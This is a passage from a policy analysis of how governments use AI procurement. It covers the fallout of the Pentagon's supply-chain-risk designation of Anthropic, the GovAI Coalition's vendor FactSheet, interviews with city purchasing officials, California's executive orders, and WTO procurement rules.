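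The appeals ruling may have a more lasting effect. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now risk a designation for openly enforcing ordinary licence terms. Its warning is close to Henderson's, and the majority's reasoning seems to allow what they fear. A developer's lawyers will consider that risk before proposing a new limit, and nobody outside the company will know about the limits they advise against.

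### Effects on Anthropic

Over a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers.

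Most of the predicted loss is still a forecast. The government cited news reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was already in force. Some of the publicity also helped the company, as the boycott of OpenAI pushed Claude to first place in Apple's App Store. Nobody can separate the effect of the dispute from the growth Anthropic would have had anyway.

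Anthropic's loss of Pentagon business is more certain. MeriTalk reported that by June the department had completed about two thirds of its move away from the company. The department would have been free to continue that move even if Anthropic had won both cases.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Claude Mythos Preview, its model for finding software vulnerabilities, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration at the White House. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using the model. Even a government determined to exclude a supplier seems to find it hard to give up a product with few substitutes.

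### When the buyer wants fewer limits

Naudé and Dimitri assume that a public buyer will ask for more safety than developers would otherwise provide. In their 2021 model, a firm that spends more on ethics is more likely to win the contract. Hegseth's memo reverses this for usage limits, because a firm that keeps them can't win. A developer that cared only about profit would drop its limits to win a contract, just as it would add safety tests if a different buyer required them.

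The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to test Claude less thoroughly, and a developer can allow every lawful use of its models and still train them carefully. But Hegseth also wrote in the memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. A buyer with that view is unlikely to reward a developer for delaying a model until it is safer.

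The appeals ruling could also help a government that wanted more safety. If the defence secretary's motive is irrelevant, a future secretary might exclude a developer whose updates keep weakening a model's safeguards, or one that refuses to let the military test for hidden behaviour. A frontier developer would respond far more to the threat of losing billions of dollars than to the loss of a $200 million agreement. The decision to exclude a developer would also depend on the judgement of one official, whom the courts would be reluctant to overrule.

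Henderson's reading would leave the government with less power of either kind. An agency could still refuse to buy from a developer whose terms it disliked, but it couldn't use the 2018 law to turn other defence contractors against a supplier that had been open about those terms. A safety-minded government would have to rely on the value of its own contracts, which is small for a frontier developer, or ask Congress for a law that applies to every developer.

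## Governments that buy on shared terms, and what purchasing officials report

A city that wants an AI company to explain how it tested its product can ask for the same things as hundreds of other public bodies. The city's own contract is usually small, and it cannot threaten the company with the loss of other companies' business, as the Pentagon could with Anthropic.

### The GovAI Coalition

AI companies hesitated to answer when staff in San José, California, asked about privacy and data use, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Colleagues in other governments had the same trouble. In the first week of November 2023, San José met with about 50 agencies, and the meeting grew into the GovAI Coalition.

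By March 2024 more than 150 local, county and state agencies had joined the GovAI Coalition, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), one of whose authors worked for San José. By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026). That month San José's city council voted to make it an independent non-profit, with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation to pay for the change. Board members will serve as individuals rather than represent their cities, according to a news story on ArcaMax. The coalition's rules make government staff eligible for the board and allow academics and non-profit groups to co-chair committees. These rules partly address Sanchez-Graells's complaint that buyers end up accepting terms that the industry wrote.

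The coalition offers buyers two main tools, a form and a contract addendum. Vendors use the form, called the AI FactSheet, to report what data they used to train a system, under what conditions they tested it, how well it performed, and what they did to make it fair and robust. A city can attach the addendum, called the Vendor Agreement, to an ordinary purchase. The agreement requires the vendor to have a plan for AI incidents, fix problems, and let the government monitor and audit the system. The coalition also keeps a registry of AI systems available to governments.

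### What a common form is worth

Suppose a small company sells cities a chatbot that answers residents' questions, and earns $4,000 a year in profit from each city. To fill in the FactSheet honestly, it would have to document its training data and measure error rates for different groups of residents, which would cost $60,000. If one city asks, the company will refuse, since it can lose at most $4,000 a year. If 40 cities ask for the same information, it risks losing $160,000 a year and has good reason to do the work. If each of the 40 wants a different set of tests, the company would have to pay most of the cost again for each one, and will probably refuse them all.

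The cities also have to be willing to go without the chatbot. If *n* cities ask, a share *w* of them would walk away after a refusal, and each is worth *m* to the company, then it pays to spend *K* on the answers when

*nwm* > *K*.

With these numbers, the company gives in once more than 15 cities ask, provided all of them would walk away if it refused. If only one in five would, it takes more than 75. If a tenth of the coalition's 900 agencies sent the company the FactSheet and a fifth of those would walk away, the company would risk losing $72,000, just enough to make it give in. How firmly members insist on the form therefore matters as much as how many members there are.

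A frontier developer is harder to influence. If all 900 agencies spent $100,000 a year on the same developer's models, the total would be $90 million, or less than 0.2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. That could well be enough to get the company to fill in a form, because answering questions takes little effort for a company of that size, but it is very unlikely to change how the company trains its models.

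### What officials in seven American cities reported

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. The interviews took place between December 2023 and June 2024 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. The researchers grouped the responses by theme and compared them with the cities' procurement handbooks and contract templates.

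Most AI reaches cities without a formal tender, according to Tech Policy Press' *Want accountable AI in government?*. Employees can buy software with a government purchasing card if it costs less than a limit that varies by city, and they can use free tools such as ChatGPT. Companies and universities also donate systems, as Palantir did when it gave New Orleans its predictive policing software. A city can "piggyback" on another government's existing contract. Vendors also add AI features to software the city already has, in some cases without telling anyone.

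A template for tenders doesn't help in most of these cases, because when an employee signs up for a free tool, the city accepts the vendor's terms of use. Cities set price limits because they assume that expensive purchases are the risky ones. That is reasonable for goods like office furniture, but AI can cost very little and still carry risk. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and an official in another described a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

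Three of the seven cities had responded by creating a separate AI review, which can cover a tool whatever it costs. Some reviewers could stop a purchase. Rebecca (a pseudonym), an IT director, asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance and turned the product down when the vendor said the information was proprietary. In other cities, where *w* in the formula was low, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

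Vendors often refused to complete FactSheets, citing intellectual property. They also refused to tell some cities how accurate a system was for different demographic groups, or whether they would train their models on the city's data. When a vendor did answer, officials did not always know how to interpret the answer. One privacy specialist said her department asked for a standard statistical measure of fit and then couldn't tell whether the number it got was good. Several officials wanted clear thresholds, and some wanted a third party to vet products.

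Piggybacking could be useful here because later buyers get the terms the first one negotiated. The City of Santa Ana's *Knowledge Assistant Licensing Agreement* (2026), a contract with the vendor Madison AI, has an appendix that lets other public bodies use it. If the first city obtains audit rights, a town of 5,000 people can have them too without hiring a lawyer, but later buyers also go without any protections the first city failed to obtain. Weak terms can last a long time, since some contracts run for a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

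### Whether vendors have changed anything

There is little evidence that the coalition has changed what vendors build or disclose. Membership figures measure only agencies' interest. The registry suggests that some companies want coalition members to find them, but a company may list a product without disclosing anything it would otherwise have kept private.

In the best example of useful disclosure from Johnson and colleagues' interviews, a vendor of autonomous drones was open about their limitations, and the city changed its rules so that nobody would fly them where they were inaccurate. No evidence links this disclosure to the FactSheet, though, and the city, not the vendor, changed its behaviour. Another city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, with no reported effect on Zoom.

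The interviews also came too early to be a fair test, because they were already half done when the coalition published its first templates in March 2024. Most of the cities planned to use only the parts they liked best. That causes fewer problems for the FactSheet than for the Vendor Agreement, because a company that has filled in the whole FactSheet can answer whichever of its questions a city selects. With the Vendor Agreement, 40 different versions would require 40 negotiations.

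The coalition could measure its own effect cheaply by sending the FactSheet to 200 vendors and telling a randomly chosen half that several hundred agencies use the same form. If that half answered more often, the common terms would be the reason.

### British and European buyers

Anna Ida Hudig, Emma Marlene Kallina and Jatinder Singh interviewed buyers, providers and procurement experts in the UK and the EU for *It's Just a Wild, Wild West* (2026), to study how governments could use their purchasing power to align public-sector AI with public interests. They identified six procurement practices they consider promising, according to the abstract in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*. Global Government Forum's *Buying AI* describes local governments that can't hold suppliers to account or get important information from them.

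Johnson and colleagues heard only from cities, so it is valuable that Hudig and her colleagues also spoke to providers. A city that gets no answer about training data will naturally suspect the vendor of hiding something, but a vendor that rents its model from a frontier developer may not know the answer.

Interviews are good evidence that something happens and of how it happens, but much weaker evidence of how common it is. If an official describes turning down a product because the vendor kept its performance secret, then at least one city can do so, and her account of the policy behind the decision may help others. Five of the seven American cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves. Even if the researchers had chosen the seven at random, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29% to 96%. They found the cities through personal contacts, and large cities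 were overrepresented. Their conclusion that most AI arrives outside formal tenders is plausible, but establishing it would require checking purchasing-card records and software contracts.

Interviews can't show whether a practice works. The six European practices are informed recommendations, and nobody has yet compared purchases that followed them with purchases that did not. The American study also influenced what it was studying, because conversations with the researchers led some cities to join peer networks or revise their purchasing.

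### California as a customer

On 30 March 2026, a few weeks after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26*. It calls procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior" and gave state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. Vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content (such as child sexual abuse material), harmful bias, and civil rights violations (including unlawful surveillance).

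The order also requires California's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, the state will tell its departments how to keep buying from the company. The order asks for proposals to bar state contracts with companies that courts have found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

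Lawyers disagreed about how much this would matter. The Government Contractor (2026) expected broad effects on companies' AI policies, nationally or even globally. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026) called the order legally modest because it only requires recommendations, which the governor can accept or ignore. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) noted that it does not change existing contracts. The modest reading looks more accurate so far, because when Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) in September, he listed the March order among his achievements but did not mention any new vendor certifications.

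California has used its purchasing power mainly to get a lower price. In July it reached an agreement with Anthropic that lets state departments, cities and counties buy Claude at half price. California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) lists free training and technical help as part of the deal, but no safety terms. Because so many governments can use the agreement, it would have been a good place for the coalition's audit rights or for a duty to report weakened safeguards, like the one in GSA's clause.

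A second purchase that month may give the state more leverage. The California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026) announced that a state-built assistant was now available to all departments, after a pilot with more than 2,700 employees. Poppy offers several companies' models through one platform, so if one model gets worse, the state can presumably move its employees to another without retraining them. This makes its threat to stop buying more believable than that of a city with a single supplier.

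Since September, California has relied more on regulation. Newsom signed two laws that month, one to approve independent organisations that check AI models for safety and one to set up a register of AI auditors. In November his administration recommended mandatory safety standards, outside testing throughout a model's training and use, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These rules would apply to AI companies whether or not they sell to the state. California is one of many customers for AI, but it has an unusual advantage as a regulator because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there.

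The two approaches could still support each other. The state must publish its criteria for independent verifiers by 1 May 2027. After that, a city whose staff can't interpret a vendor's test results could ask for a report from an approved verifier. This would be better than the certifications in the March order, which rely on what vendors say about themselves. But buyers who can't judge an AI system may be no better at judging an audit of it, a new problem that an article from the Open Contracting Partnership (2024) compares to a market for used cars.

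### What trade law allows

The EU and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose revised text took effect in 2014. China is not a member. In purchases the agreement covers, a government must treat suppliers from other members no worse than its own. Each member lists the authorities and types of purchase it opens to them. The American list includes GSA and 37 states, among them California, but no cities. Neither the EU nor the United States opened research services to foreign bidders, so the EU can reserve a pre-commercial procurement for European firms.

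Safety requirements fit the agreement fairly well. It requires governments to describe what they want in terms of performance where appropriate, and to base technical specifications on international standards where these exist. A test that every bidder must pass, foreign or domestic, meets both conditions.

Conditions about a supplier's other business are riskier. The agreement allows only conditions for taking part that are essential for showing that the supplier can do the job. In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law that penalised bidders for doing business in Burma, which had a military government. The EU and Japan complained under an earlier version of the agreement, but they suspended their case in February 1999 and it lapsed a year later, so the WTO never ruled. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in June 2000 because it conflicted with a federal sanctions law. A buyer should be able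 to ask how a developer tested the chatbot on offer without facing a similar complaint, but might face one if it makes the sale depend on how the developer handles its unreleased models. The risk from California's plan to exclude companies over court findings is probably somewhere in between, since the agreement's current text allows exclusion after a final judgment for a serious offence.

The security exception in Article III of the agreement lets a government take any action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests when it buys weapons, or in purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". The words "it considers" leave much of the judgement to the government. The exception clearly covers a military targeting system but not a chatbot that helps people renew their driving licences. The ban on foreign AI in GSA's March draft did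 not distinguish between such purchases, so the United States would have had to read the exception very broadly to defend the ban against European suppliers.

The agreement also limits how far the proposed Public Procurement Act could shut out American bidders, because the United States has promised European companies access to some of its own purchases. But any member can withdraw at 60 days' notice, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the agreement's effect on American purchasing. Enforcement is also weak, because a government can block a WTO ruling by appealing to a body that has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

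### Common tests with separate pass marks

Governments within the United States disagree about what to ask of AI vendors. California wants vendors to explain how they prevent harmful bias, while the federal government wants politically neutral models. Ropes & Gray sees the March order as part of a growing contest between the two over the future of AI regulation. The EU's model clauses take a third position, requiring suppliers to check their training data for bias.

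Governments could avoid much of this conflict by agreeing on what suppliers should measure and letting each buyer set its own limits. Suppose all three ask the maker of fraud-detection software for its false-alarm rate in each group of claimants, and the rates are 4% for one group and 7% for another. A European city might reject any gap above two percentage points, while a federal agency might look only at the overall rate. The supplier would still run one set of tests, and every buyer would know about the gap.

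Buyers on both sides could already cite several documents, though none contains such a test.

| Standard or arrangement | What a buyer could use it for | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency | A common structure for contract clauses | Pass marks |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 | A certificate that a company manages AI risks systematically | Evidence about a particular model |
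| IEEE 3119-2025, a standard for buying AI | A procedure, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract | Tests for the product |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Methods that several governments have tried on the same model | A result that a supplier can show to a buyer |

The Federation of American Scientists wants states to base their contract clauses on the NIST framework. Neural Horizons writes in *The Procurement Blindfold* that the IEEE standard treats an AI purchase as a risk-management process of its own. The standard could help an inexperienced city, but two cities could both follow it and still ask a vendor for entirely different evidence.

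The network of safety institutes, since renamed, comes closest to joint testing. The EU and the United States were among its founding members in November 2024, and several of its institutes have tested the same models together to compare and improve their methods, not to approve products. If they published a fixed version of one test each year, a purchasing office in Lyon or Sacramento could require the result without knowing how to build the test.

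Governments could agree on tests without a new treaty, and they will have several chances to begin in the next year. GSA still has to turn its clause into a formal rule, California's criteria for verifiers are due in May 2027, and the EU's first rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027.
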